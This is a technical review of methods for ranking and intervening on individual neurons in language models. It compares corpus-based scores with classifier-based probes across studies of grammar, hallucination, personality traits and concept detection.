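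An ablation study does not always test whether the language model uses the neurons. In their ablation study, Durrani and colleagues zeroed neurons in the classifier's input and left the language model alone, so their results concern encoded information. The same is true of Blicharz and Grunwald's results, because they patched activations and then passed them to a Ridge classifier.

Whether a model uses some information also depends on which output researchers measure. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an exploratory experiment on models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers replaced the model's whole hidden state at one point in the reasoning. The next candidate answer the model mentioned switched to the intended alternative in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position in the same text. The final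 answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement.

### Setting neurons to zero

Antverg and Belinkov ran their interventions on English, Spanish and French, the languages for which they had software to analyse the model's output. They studied tense and number in all three languages and gender in Spanish and French. They used three layers for each combination of language and attribute, giving 24 configurations per model.

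In each configuration, they ran the model up to layer 2, 7 or 12, altered the top $k$ neurons of a ranking, and ran the rest of the model. They altered these neurons for every word in the sentence that had the attribute, so the model could not copy an adjective's gender from an unaltered article. They hid no words, so the unaltered model would normally return each word it received, and they counted any other prediction as an error.

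Setting neurons to zero had surprisingly little effect. In multilingual BERT, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not increase errors. When errors did appear, they had little to do with the attribute. The model mostly predicted common words such as "and" and "if", and after 600 to 700 neurons were zeroed, it predicted meaningless punctuation. The three rankings gave similar results, and in some configurations zeroing the neurons ranked worst worked better than zeroing those ranked best.

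One likely reason is that the remaining neurons may contain the same information. The task is also easy. A vector with half its neurons intact may still identify a Spanish verb well enough to reproduce it, and reproducing the verb also reproduces its tense. The result therefore doesn't show that the zeroed neurons are useless for harder predictions.

Zero is also an arbitrary value for these neurons. Setting a neuron to zero is a large change if its average activation is 5, but a very small one if its average is 0.1. Zeroing does not push the vector towards another tense or gender in either case.

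### Shifting neurons towards another label

Antverg and Belinkov's second intervention does push the vector in a particular direction. To change a word from value $z$ to value $z'$, such as from feminine to masculine, they move each selected neuron $n$ along the difference between the two class averages:

$$h_n \leftarrow h_n + \alpha_n\,\bigl(q_n(z') - q_n(z)\bigr).$$

Here $q_n(z)$ is the neuron's average activation on words with value $z$, as in the formula for Probeless. The coefficient $\alpha_n$ depends on the neuron's rank, falling from 8 for the top neuron to 0 for the last. Antverg and Belinkov tried maximum values from 1 to 12. Small values changed few words, and larger ones changed more but also caused more unrelated errors, so they chose 8 as a compromise.

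A coefficient of 8 shifts activations a lot. If a neuron's activation averages 0.2 on feminine words and 0.5 on masculine ones, the shift adds 2.4, raising the activation on a typical feminine word to 2.6, far above the masculine average. The experiment can show that the output responds to these neurons, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on them at their ordinary values.

A successful shift should change the attribute and nothing else. Antverg and Belinkov therefore measure the share of predictions that keep the original word's lemma (its dictionary form) but change the attribute's value. If the input is "makes" and the researcher shifts its tense, "made" counts because it is the past tense of the same verb. "Make" doesn't count because its tense has not changed, and "prepared" doesn't count because it is a different verb.

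The score usually can't reach 100%. For example, the Spanish noun "mesa" (table) is always feminine, so no prediction can keep its lemma and change its gender. Scores for different attributes are therefore hard to compare, but all neuron rankings for the same attribute have the same limit.

Shifting neurons changed predictions far more often than zeroing them. For Spanish gender in layer 2 of multilingual BERT, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons produced the correct lemma but the wrong gender in 37% of predictions, and errors of any kind in 49%. Zeroing the same number of neurons from the same ranking gave 0% and 1%.

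### Which ranking changes the output most

As Antverg and Belinkov shifted more neurons, the score rose and then levelled off, while the number of unrelated errors kept growing. They compared the rankings at the point where each one levelled off. Averaging their published results over the 24 configurations gives the following scores, with the average number of neurons needed to reach them:

| Model | Linear weights | Gaussian | Probeless |
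|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 21%, 93 neurons | 16%, 91 neurons | 25%, 59 neurons |
| XLM-R | 20%, 79 neurons | 9%, 90 neurons | 20%, 51 neurons |
| Single-language models | 36%, 51 neurons | 32%, 53 neurons | 36%, 33 neurons |

Probeless has the clearest lead in multilingual BERT, where it scores highest in 19 of the 24 configurations and the linear ranking scores highest in the other five. Probeless also needs fewer neurons than the linear ranking in 20 of the 24.

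In XLM-R, the linear ranking is as effective as Probeless on average but needs about 50% more neurons. To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov used three single-language models (English, Spanish and French), and they describe Probeless as superior in most of those experiments. Probeless does have the highest score in 13 of 24, but on French tense it scored only 9% to 13%, compared with 17% to 36% for the linear ranking, which is enough to cancel its lead in the average. Its more consistent advantage is that it reaches its best score with fewer neurons.

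The linear ranking also beat Probeless on English tense in all nine comparisons, one for each layer of each model. The margins are often small, but such a consistent result is hard to dismiss as noise, even though the layers of one model are not independent tests.

The Gaussian ranking comes last on average in all three rows, although it was the best ranking for small sets in the probing experiments. Antverg and Belinkov take this as further evidence that it did well there because the classifier memorises words. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the Gaussian ranking also came first with ten neurons when they tested it with the linear classifier.

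Neurons that nearly duplicate each other may be a better explanation. Suppose the later layers add up ten neurons that carry the same tense signal. The Gaussian method's greedy search selects one and skips the other nine, which is efficient for prediction. But shifting that one neuron moves the sum only a tenth as much as shifting all ten. Probeless tends to list the ten together, and this redundancy lowers its accuracy in a probing test but increases the effect of shifting the neurons it selects.

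Intervening on Probeless neurons also affects more than the target attribute. Their overall error rate was significantly higher than that of the other rankings, and in the Spanish example, 12 of the 49 percentage points were not the intended kind of error. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model also uses for other attributes. This is a drawback for researchers who want to edit one property without changing the rest of the text.

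### Whether the test favours Probeless

The shift uses the same averages that Probeless uses to rank neurons. This may give Probeless an advantage, much as a test with a classifier may favour rankings from that classifier. This is an inference from the two formulas, and nobody appears to have measured the advantage.

The intervention moves neuron $n$ by $\alpha_n |d_n|$, where $d_n$ is the difference between its two class averages. For an attribute with two values, Probeless sorts neurons by $|d_n|$, so it assigns the largest coefficients to the neurons with the largest differences. No other choice of $k$ neurons moves the vector further. Probeless could therefore cause more changes of gender, and more errors of every other kind, even if the model relied equally on all neurons.

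*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) provides a way to separate the size of a push from the model's sensitivity to it. It measures how strongly a model expresses a concept by the probability of words that name the concept, and traces small changes in the activations forward to that probability. For a shift small enough that the response is roughly linear, the effect of Antverg and Belinkov's intervention would be

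$$\text{effect} \approx \sum_n g_n\,\alpha_n\,d_n,$$

where $g_n$ is the sensitivity of the output to neuron $n$. Probeless knows $d_n$ but not $g_n$. If one neuron has $d = 1$ and $g = 1$, and another has $d = 0.2$ and $g = 3$, then shifting each with the same coefficient favours the one with $d = 1$ by 1 to 0.6, although the output is three times as sensitive to the other.

The test can reasonably be defended, because a neuron whose activation barely differs between the past and present tense can't transmit much of that difference to the output, however sensitive the output is to that neuron. On this view, $g_n d_n$ is the right measure of how much the model uses a neuron for tense, and a ranking that gets $d_n$ right has some merit.

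The defence does not cover suppressors, neurons that help a classifier only by cancelling noise. The later layers might use a suppressor as the classifier does, in which case changing it would change the output. But the intervention never changes it, because its mean difference is zero. Suppressors therefore take up places in a linear ranking without affecting the result of this test, whether or not the model uses them.

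The test of reversed rankings has a similar weakness. Antverg and Belinkov report that shifting neurons in reversed order had no effect on the output, and they treat this as a sign that the rankings are consistent. For Probeless, this result is almost guaranteed, because the neurons at the bottom of its list have nearly the same average activation for each value of the concept, so the shift barely moves them.

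The advantage is not decisive, since the linear ranking matches Probeless in XLM-R and beats it on English tense. In those cases the linear ranking usually moves the vector less, so its neurons may matter more to the output for each unit of movement. A fairer comparison would scale the shifts so that every ranking moves the vector by the same distance, then measure how often the attribute changes at a given rate of unrelated errors.

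### Neurons that predict medical errors

More recent studies have looked at concepts further from grammar. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) searched for MLP neurons that indicate when a model is about to hallucinate an answer to a medical question. They tested three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of questions. Their main ranking is corpus-based and scores each neuron by its AUC, counting a neuron as useful whether its activation is higher or lower for hallucinated answers. They also selected neurons with a Lasso-penalised classifier.

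Probes on a single layer predicted hallucination fairly easily, with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.86. The choice of neurons mattered only for sets of fewer than about 50, and by about 300 neurons a random set did as well as the top-ranked one.

Controlling the model's output through the selected neurons was much harder. When Vankadaru and colleagues altered these neurons on held-out questions, their measure of change in the output was 0.012, against 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. Stronger interventions did not make correct answers more likely, and none of the 16 combinations of model and question set showed a significant benefit. Several combinations had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers in the test data, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected there.

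The experiment is a weaker test of neuron rankings than its title suggests. According to the description of the method, it altered the neurons with the highest CETT scores. CETT measures how much a neuron contributes to its layer's output, so a neuron can score highly even if it is unrelated to hallucination. If the description is accurate, the experiment did not alter the neurons that AUC or Lasso ranked highest. Vankadaru and colleagues also steered along the difference between the mean activations for hallucinated and correct answers, which is closer to a corpus-based method, but this did not give reliable control either.

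There is a further problem with the predictions themselves. The hallucination rates differ enormously between the question sets. For PMC-LLaMA, one of the medical models, they are 71% and 75% on two sets of exam questions but only 7% on an automatically generated set. The probes' results appear to cover all four sets combined, so a probe can do well just by recognising where a question comes from. The published counts are enough to work out the AUC of a guesser that knows only the question set:

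| Model | AUC of the probe | AUC from the question set alone |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.86 | 0.67 |

For PMC-LLaMA and Meditron, the probe is barely better than this guesser. Within each of the two exam sets, Meditron's probes reached only 0.61 and 0.58. Many of the top-ranked neurons may therefore distinguish exam questions from questions about research abstracts, and there is no reason to expect that changing such neurons would correct an answer. This problem of a badly matched contrast set affects corpus scores and classifiers equally. It is less serious for Llama, whose probe does much better than the guesser.

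Even a perfect set of hallucination neurons might give little control. Multilingual BERT can already produce the word "made" when a change of tense calls for it, but altering a medical model's activations can't make it produce a correct diagnosis it hasn't learned.

### Personality concepts

*Psychological Concept Neurons*, the questionnaire study that ranks MLP units by average precision, allows a more direct comparison between what a probe reads and what the model outputs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was asked to name the trait that a statement describes. To push the model from one trait to another, the researchers raised the top 30% of units for the target trait to 99th-percentile values and lowered the top 30% for the original trait to 1st-percentile values.

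The first interventions were on layer 16, where 30% is about 4,300 units per trait. Afterward, a linear probe on that layer switched to the target trait more than 80% of the time for some traits. Raising the target trait's units alone caused fairly clean switches, but lowering the original trait's units mostly switched the probe to one of the other three traits instead of the target.

When the researchers altered only layer 16 and had the model generate its own answer, it almost never named the target trait. Altering the top 30% of units across the whole model, roughly 138,000 per trait, produced the intended answer up to about half the time, with the best results for Extraversion. Attempts to induce Agreeableness or Negative Emotionality often produced the answer "Extraversion" instead.

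An intervention in layer 16 can make a probe predict a different trait while the model still gives its original answer. This contrast is more informative than the probe's result alone, because the altered units contribute directly to the vector the probe uses. The researchers suggest that processing elsewhere in the model counteracts the change, and attention may be one route. They altered activations only at the step where the model produces its answer, so later layers could still retrieve the original trait from the statement's tokens.

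The published results don't include a comparison with an equally large random set of units. Forcing 30% of a model's units to extreme values may well disrupt it, so some of the changed answers could have little to do with the chosen traits. The frequent switches to Extraversion could be a sign of such disruption, although the researchers attribute them to units that Extraversion shares with other traits.

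### Ranking neurons by what happens without them

Another approach ranks neurons by the effect of removing them rather than by association. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared such a ranking with a corpus-based one in five Qwen and Gemma models. The models received a record containing a website's domain name and IP address and had to copy one of the two. The neurons in this study are single coordinates of the output of an attention head, which is one of several parallel parts of the attention step.

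For the causal ranking, Kadir and colleagues zeroed each neuron in turn and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. For the corpus-based ranking, they sorted each neuron's activations into eight bins and calculated the information gain, which is how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about the type of prompt. Both rankings covered only neurons in attention heads that had already passed a causal test.

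The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models. In three others, the top neurons were different but in the same head, and in the last they were in different heads. The agreement about heads is less impressive than it sounds, because in one of those three models only one head had passed the earlier test, so both top neurons had to be in it.

Kadir and colleagues rightly say that the rankings measure different things, but the difference goes beyond cause and association. The information gain measures how well a neuron distinguishes a prompt with a network record from an arithmetic question without one, so a neuron that responds to any website record would score highly even if it had no role in copying the address. The causal ranking measures the copying itself. The comparison would have been fairer if the contrast set had used prompts that contain the same record but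 ask an unrelated question, which Kadir and colleagues had and used elsewhere in the study. Comparing only the top neuron is also a harsh test when several neurons may be near-copies.

The study also shows that a neuron chosen for its causal effect may be a poor detector. A classifier using only the top causal neuron reached an AUC of at least 0.97 on held-out prompts in four of the five models, but only 0.67 in the fifth, no better than a typical randomly chosen neuron. On network records from an independent source, the same single-neuron classifiers scored between 0.29 and 0.87, and three were worse than guessing. Classifiers that used all the coordinates of the selected heads stayed at 0.97 or above. The later layers presumably combine many coordinates too, so a neuron can contribute to the answer without being a reliable signal on its own.

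### A ranking built on removal

*NEAT*, which belongs to neither family, also ranks neurons by the effect of switching them off. It measures this effect for MLP neurons in GPT-2 Large on a single input, a concept vector that averages the model's final-layer vectors over 2,000 example sentences. To save computation, it passes the altered layer's output straight to the final prediction step, so the score misses any effect a neuron has through later layers.

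Its results on gender are striking. The model had to continue short biographies, and the researchers checked whether it gave more probability to masculine or feminine words. Switching off a few neurons had these effects on accuracy:

| Neurons switched off | Biographies of men | Biographies of women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| Top "male" neuron | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| Top 11 "male" neurons | 5.0% | 99.2% |
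| Top "female" neuron | 97.6% | 13.9% |
| Top 11 "female" neurons | 96.5% | 2.9% |

A single neuron can evidently have a large effect on the output, whereas zeroing hundreds of neurons in multilingual BERT had no effect. The difference between the units may explain part of this contrast. But the *NEAT* ranking also selects neurons for their effect on words such as "he" and "king", which is nearly what the test measures. The ranking and the test match even more closely here than they do for Probeless.

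The accuracies also suggest that "neurons for gender" is too broad a description. With the male neurons switched off, the model treated almost everyone as a woman. If switching them off had erased the information about gender, the model should have been right about half the time for both sexes. The neurons seem to promote masculine words, while the information about whom the text describes may be somewhere else.

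The evidence on hate speech is weaker. Switching off ten neurons lowered the average probability of the final token in ten hateful sentences to about 0.000005. The token's rank fell to around 15,000th, so the model was no longer making sensible predictions for these sentences. Without a test on ordinary sentences, we can't tell whether GPT-2 needs these neurons for hate speech in particular or for any text. The final tokens also may not have been hateful words. When ten neurons chosen by another method were switched off, the model still gave these tokens an average probability of 0.99, which would be more typical of closing punctuation.

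### What this means for choosing neurons

None of these recent studies compares a corpus-based list of neurons with a classifier-based one by altering the neurons on both. The evidence that one family of methods finds more of the neurons that models use therefore comes mainly from Antverg and Belinkov. Their results favour Probeless in multilingual BERT. Elsewhere, its advantage is mostly that it needs fewer neurons. Their test may be biased towards Probeless, and it covers three grammatical attributes in three languages.

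Rankings by association are still useful as shortlists. Zeroing each of 768 neurons in turn over 200 sentences takes about 154,000 runs of the remaining layers, while testing only the top 50 takes 10,000. Researchers should alter groups of neurons as well as single ones, because removing one of two nearly identical neurons may change nothing even if the model relies on both. They should also compare the results with those from random groups of the same size, and measure what else changes.

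The two families can also do different jobs in one system. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) uses a sparse probe to detect when a model is about to misuse a tool such as a search function. To correct the model, it uses the difference between what a larger set of selected neurons writes into the model, on average, in correct and failed attempts. The paper states that the probe's neurons need not be a means of control. Separating detection from correction makes sense because pushing a suppressor in the direction of its probe weight would not reproduce anything that happens when the model succeeds.

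Choosing neurons by their association with a concept can also miss neurons that matter. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used attribution, which traces contributions to particular predictions, to find an MLP neuron involved in naming state capitals. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, rescaling this neuron could change its top answer from "Austin" to "Texas". In a majority of the examples, rescaling likewise changed the top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron responds to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals, a concept researchers would be unlikely to annotate in advance.

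Researchers can sometimes steer a model on a task even when probes find no information about that task in its activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. When the task was naming an object's colour, function vectors worked on most of the six models, but no probe found information about the task beyond what a control task could explain. In one Llama model, the probe scored 0.82 on the real task and 0.88 on the control. A better probe might find such information, but researchers who intervene only where these probes succeed would miss this task.

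## Whether the findings hold in larger models and for other units

Antverg and Belinkov, like Fan and colleagues, compared the two families of methods on BERT and related models, which have 768 neurons per layer. These models are encoders, which turn text into vectors instead of generating new text. Most current language models generate text and are far larger. Pythia 6.9B, a research model with 6.9 billion parameters, is small by current standards but has 16,384 MLP units in each of its 32 layers, or 524,288 in total.

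### Costs and chance findings

The Gaussian classifier scales worst to larger models because it needs a covariance for every pair of neurons. One layer of Pythia 6.9B requires about 134 million variances and covariances for each value of an attribute, compared with about 295,000 for a BERT layer. All the layers together would require about 137 billion, or 550 gigabytes at four bytes each.

A linear classifier needs only one weight per neuron and label, but training it takes many passes over the activations, while computing a difference in means takes only one. On a corpus of 40,000 words, like the one Fan and colleagues used, the MLP units of Pythia 6.9B produce 21 billion activations.

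Large models also tend to have more neurons than a researcher has labelled examples. With 1,000 labelled sentences and 16,384 neurons, a linear classifier without a penalty can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. Infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels equally well, so the penalty largely determines which neurons rank highest. With a Lasso penalty, the best fit never needs more nonzero weights than there are examples, so the number of neurons Lasso selects can depend on how much text the researcher labelled.

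The largest corpus score expected by chance grows slowly with the number of neurons. Suppose that no neuron is related to the concept, and that a researcher computes each neuron's standardised difference in means from 100 words in each class. The largest of 768 independent differences would typically be about 0.47 standard deviations, and the largest of 524,288 would be about 0.68. That is an increase of less than half for nearly 700 times as many neurons. Testing the top neurons on new text exposes these false positives.

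### How superposition affects the two families

The other difficulty is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Gurnee and colleagues give a small construction that shows how this can work when only one concept is present at a time. They place the concepts at equal distances around a circle and use the two coordinates as the activations of two neurons. With five concepts, the activations are:

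| Concept | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.14 |
| 3 | −0.97 | 0.71 |
| 4 | −0.97 | −0.71 |
| 5 | 0.37 | −1.14 |

Neither neuron alone can identify concept 3. P has the same activation for concepts 3 and 4, and Q's activation for concept 3 lies between its values for concepts 1 and 2, so no single threshold on either neuron separates concept 3 from the rest. But the weighted sum −0.97P + 0.71Q is 1.45 for concept 3 and at most 0.45 for any other concept, so a linear classifier that uses both neurons can detect concept 3 perfectly.

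A corpus method still finds both neurons. If the five concepts are equally common, the mean differences for concept 3 are about 1.22 for P and 0.88 for Q in absolute value. Superposition therefore doesn't necessarily hide neurons from a corpus score the way neuron D was hidden in the earlier toy example. However, the score doesn't show how to combine the neurons, and the same neurons will appear on the lists for several concepts.

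The construction describes how a model might store concepts in a layer's output. Gurnee and colleagues say that superposition among MLP units is less well understood, but they found a likely case in Pythia 1B. Three MLP units in an early layer respond to "social security" but mostly not to either word without the other. Each also responds to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

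The contrast set can easily hide this kind of overlap. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound terms, comparing each with phrases that contained only one of its words. Many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many other phrases. Looking at the strongest activations can also miss the overlap. For one neuron in the smallest Pythia model, 16 of the top 20 examples came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", although the neuron also responds to "prime factors".

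### Sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues adapted the classifier-based approach to larger models with sparse probing. A $k$-sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use at most $k$ neurons. To choose the neurons in a layer, they used a procedure called adaptive thresholding:

1. Rank the layer's MLP units by difference in means and keep the top 1,024.
2. Train a logistic regression with an elastic net penalty on these units.
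3. Keep the units with the largest weights, retrain on those alone, and repeat with fewer units each time.

The method starts with a corpus-based ranking, so it combines the two families. Retraining also makes ranking by weight less risky, because each round fits new weights without the neurons already removed.

For small values of $k$, they searched for the provably best set, but only among the top 50 units by difference in means. They stopped each search after a minute, and searches with larger $k$ often reached this limit, so many of the resulting sets are not proven to be the best.

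"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" applied sparse probing to seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest has 12,288 MLP neurons. The more than 100 concepts included parts of speech, verb tense, programming languages, LaTeX features, and facts about people such as their occupation. For properties of a whole passage, such as whether it is in French, the paper averaged each neuron's activations over the passage.

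The number of neurons needed to represent a concept varies with layer depth. In early layers, sparse combinations of polysemantic neurons represent many concepts, including compound terms. In middle layers, a single neuron is often enough to represent the general context of a passage. For example, one neuron in Pythia 1B responds to the word "return" in code written in Go but not in other programming languages. Gurnee and colleagues also found large input weights and strongly negative biases in roughly the first quarter of the layers, as their model of superposition predicts, though they acknowledge that other factors could produce this pattern.

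Model size has a less consistent effect. On average, larger models represent concepts with fewer neurons, clearly so for programming languages and facts about people, but parts of speech and compound terms show similar sparsity at every size. Some simple properties of the text need fewer neurons in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models learn rarer concepts, some of which get their own neurons, but also split broad concepts into narrower ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capitals then needs more neurons in the larger model.

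A concept that needs several neurons may therefore not be in superposition. "Athlete" could be the union of separate neurons for different sports, and "living female soccer player" could be a combination of three neurons, one for each of its parts. Both would give poor results with one neuron and good results with several.

Sparse probing does not work for some concepts. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish true statements from false ones, small sets of neurons did poorly. Accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that the probe was detecting that a statement's ending was unexpected, not that the statement was false.

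### Ranking Pythia's neurons by means and by weights

An appendix to the sparse probing study contains a direct comparison of the two families on MLP units. For each model, concept and layer, Gurnee and colleagues selected up to eight neurons with several methods and trained a new logistic regression on each selection. They report the F1 score, which balances the share of detections that are correct against the share of the concept's examples that the probe detects. The scores come from text outside the training data, and are averages over models and concepts, using the best layer in each case:

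| Selection method | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 3 neurons | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Lasso weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |
| Random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |

The difference in means is better for choosing one or two neurons, and the Lasso ranking is better for three or more. This fits the idea that a classifier's main advantage is choosing neurons that complement each other. But the differences are small, at most 1.6 points, and both methods do far better than random selection.

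Every method except the exact search, including the Lasso ranking, could choose only from the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences. In Pythia 6.9B, this removes about 94% of each layer, including nearly all the neurons that would help only by cancelling noise. The Lasso's lead in that model must therefore come mainly from choosing less redundant neurons among those that respond to the concept. The shortlist may also help the Lasso by leaving fewer irrelevant neurons to overfit.

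These results differ somewhat from those for multilingual BERT, where Probeless beat the ranking by linear weights under both classifiers when the classifiers used ten neurons. The shortlist or the change from layer outputs to MLP units could explain the difference. Gurnee and colleagues also tested their selections only with logistic regression, which may favour the Lasso.

The comparison also included the F-statistic, which for two classes ranks neurons in the same order as the difference in means divided by the within-class spread. Its scores were within 0.001 of those for the raw difference at every size. Differences in scale between neurons therefore seem to matter little within one layer of MLP units, at least after a shortlist based on raw differences has removed the neurons with the smallest activations.

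A brief search of preprints found no 2025 or 2026 study that ranks the same neurons of a large generative model with both corpus-based and classifier-based methods and compares the rankings, though one may exist. Vankadaru and colleagues used both approaches, but their Lasso probes kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, far more than the number at which random sets did as well as top-ranked ones. Lists this long would help little in comparing the rankings.

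Other recent work still uses Lasso probes but doesn't settle the dispute. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, in models including Llama and Gemma. The selected neurons are spread across many layers, so probing only one layer would miss many of them. There is a high concentration in the last layer, which may partly reflect larger activations there.

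### Statistics over every layer

Researchers can apply corpus-based scores to a large model with few changes. The simplest score counts how often each neuron is active. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) uses such a count to compare ways of prompting a multilingual model. The procedure adds one to a neuron's count whenever its activation is positive, then keeps the neurons with the highest counts, up to a chosen percentile. The paper credits this cutoff to Tang and colleagues (2024), who looked for neurons specific to particular languages. An alternative version adds neurons in descending order of count until they account for a chosen share of all activations.

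Researchers can't tell whether a neuron is specific to a language by counting how often it is active in that language alone. A neuron that is active on 90% of French tokens and 88% of English ones has a higher French count than one that is active on 40% of French tokens and 1% of English ones, but the second distinguishes the languages far better. Researchers need to compare the rates across languages, as *Language Arithmetics* does. The texts should also cover similar subjects in each language, or a neuron that responds to a subject may seem to respond to a language. Wilam similarly criticizes studies that use passages of real text, such as that of Tang and colleagues, for not controlling what else varies between the passages.

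Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, applied average precision to Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Their approach is also called ExpertLens. For each everyday concept, such as "cat", they had a language model write 400 sentences about it and drew 1,000 contrast sentences from those written for other concepts. They counted a neuron as an expert if its average precision was above a threshold.

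They then tested whether concepts that people consider similar have similar sets of experts, by comparing the overlap between sets (IoU) with human similarity ratings for 1,000 word pairs. With a threshold of 0.5, the rank correlation was 0.70 for the smallest model, 0.77 for the middle one and 0.79 for the largest, close to the agreement of 0.84 between people. The sets of experts evidently reflect meaning, and the correlation is almost as high for a model with 1 billion parameters as for one with 12 billion.

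The same correlation was at most 0.25 when computed from the models' vectors for single words, which Fedzechkina and colleagues take as a reason to prefer neurons. This comparison is uneven, because the expert sets are based on 400 sentences per concept, while each vector is based on one word without context. Averaging the vectors over the same sentences would make the comparison fairer.

They also interpret a score of 0.5 as the boundary between neurons positively and negatively associated with a concept. But with 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences, an unrelated neuron would score about 0.29, so a threshold of 0.5 excludes neurons with a weaker positive association.

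In a pilot study with GPT-2, the expert sets were fairly stable, with an overlap of about 0.8 between sets from different samples of sentences. Blicharz and Grunwald's Lasso lists for BERT overlapped less, between 0.46 and 0.75. This is only weak evidence that corpus scores are more repeatable than the Lasso lists, because the models, concepts and list lengths differ, but the analysis of redundant neurons also predicts this difference.

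Narrow concepts also shared experts with broader ones. In the largest model, 42% of the experts common to "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal", and the figure for sports was 76%. The two baselines never exceeded 15% in any of the ten groups of concepts tested. This overlap helps show how the model organises concepts, but it also means that many neurons on the "dog" list are not specific to dogs.

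Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, scored every neuron in models with up to 32 billion parameters, including those in attention layers. For each token, they measure how much a neuron's contribution points in the same direction as the total output of its attention or MLP block. They average this over text from one domain, such as code, and subtract a penalty for uncertainty. For large samples, the score is approximately

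$$\bar{e}_n - 1.65\,\frac{s_n}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $\bar{e}_n$ is neuron $n$'s average contribution in that direction, $s_n$ is its standard deviation and $N$ is the number of observations. A negative result counts as zero.

Wang and colleagues want this score to favour neurons that contribute consistently. But the penalty for variation shrinks as the sample grows, so with enough text the ranking approaches a ranking by average contribution, however much a neuron varies. The score also has no contrast set, so finding neurons specific to code takes a separate step, in which they remove neurons that also rank highly on reference text.

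They report that scoring takes about a hundredth of the compute that gradient-based attribution does, and that suppressing the neurons selected by scoring has effects more specific to the target domain. This supports using low-compute statistics in models of this size, but none of their baselines is a trained classifier.

The two families can also work in sequence. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) scores feed-forward neurons individually, selects as many of the highest-ranked ones as the model's layer vector has dimensions, and trains a linear probe on them to detect factual errors. In three language models, these probes reached AUCs of 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753, and did better than probes trained on the final layer's output. Probes on the lowest-ranked neurons were close to chance, at 0.507 to 0.520.

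The lowest-ranked neurons might do badly simply because their activations barely vary, so the paper also tests neurons with low scores but high variance. These reached only 0.568 to 0.600, which strengthens the evidence that the ranking finds relevant neurons. Still, the probe uses a large set of neurons, consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' difficulty in finding a small set for false statements.

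### Directions instead of neurons

If models represent concepts as directions that combine many neurons, researchers may prefer to look for the direction itself. They can get one from a difference in means or from a classifier's weights. To detect a concept, they multiply each neuron's activation by the corresponding entry of the direction and add up the results. Used this way, the difference in means combines all the neurons, even though each of its entries comes from a single neuron.

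*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such directions in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, using 500 concepts and two layers of each model. For each concept, a language model generated 72 passages that express it, and 72 other passages formed the contrast set. The test data included harder negatives, in which an ambiguous word appears in an unrelated sense.

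They also tested features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction, and ideally represents one concept. Researchers use them as a way to undo superposition. The average AUCs for detecting concepts were:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
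| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled passages | 0.917 |
| Classifier on word counts, without the language model | 0.914 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its existing description | 0.695 |

The scores of the difference in means and the probe do not differ significantly, and their order varies. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the difference in means scored higher in layer 20 (0.955 against 0.933), while the probe scored higher in layer 31 (0.942 against 0.921). In theory, a probe with enough text should do at least as well as the difference in means, but with only 144 training passages, errors in its weights may offset this advantage. The labels are also noisy for both methods, because every token in a positive passage counts as an example of the concept.

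One reason for caution is that the classifier on word counts comes within three points of the best methods without using Gemma's activations, so individual words are enough to identify most of these concepts. A test with concepts that depend less on vocabulary might separate the two approaches more clearly.

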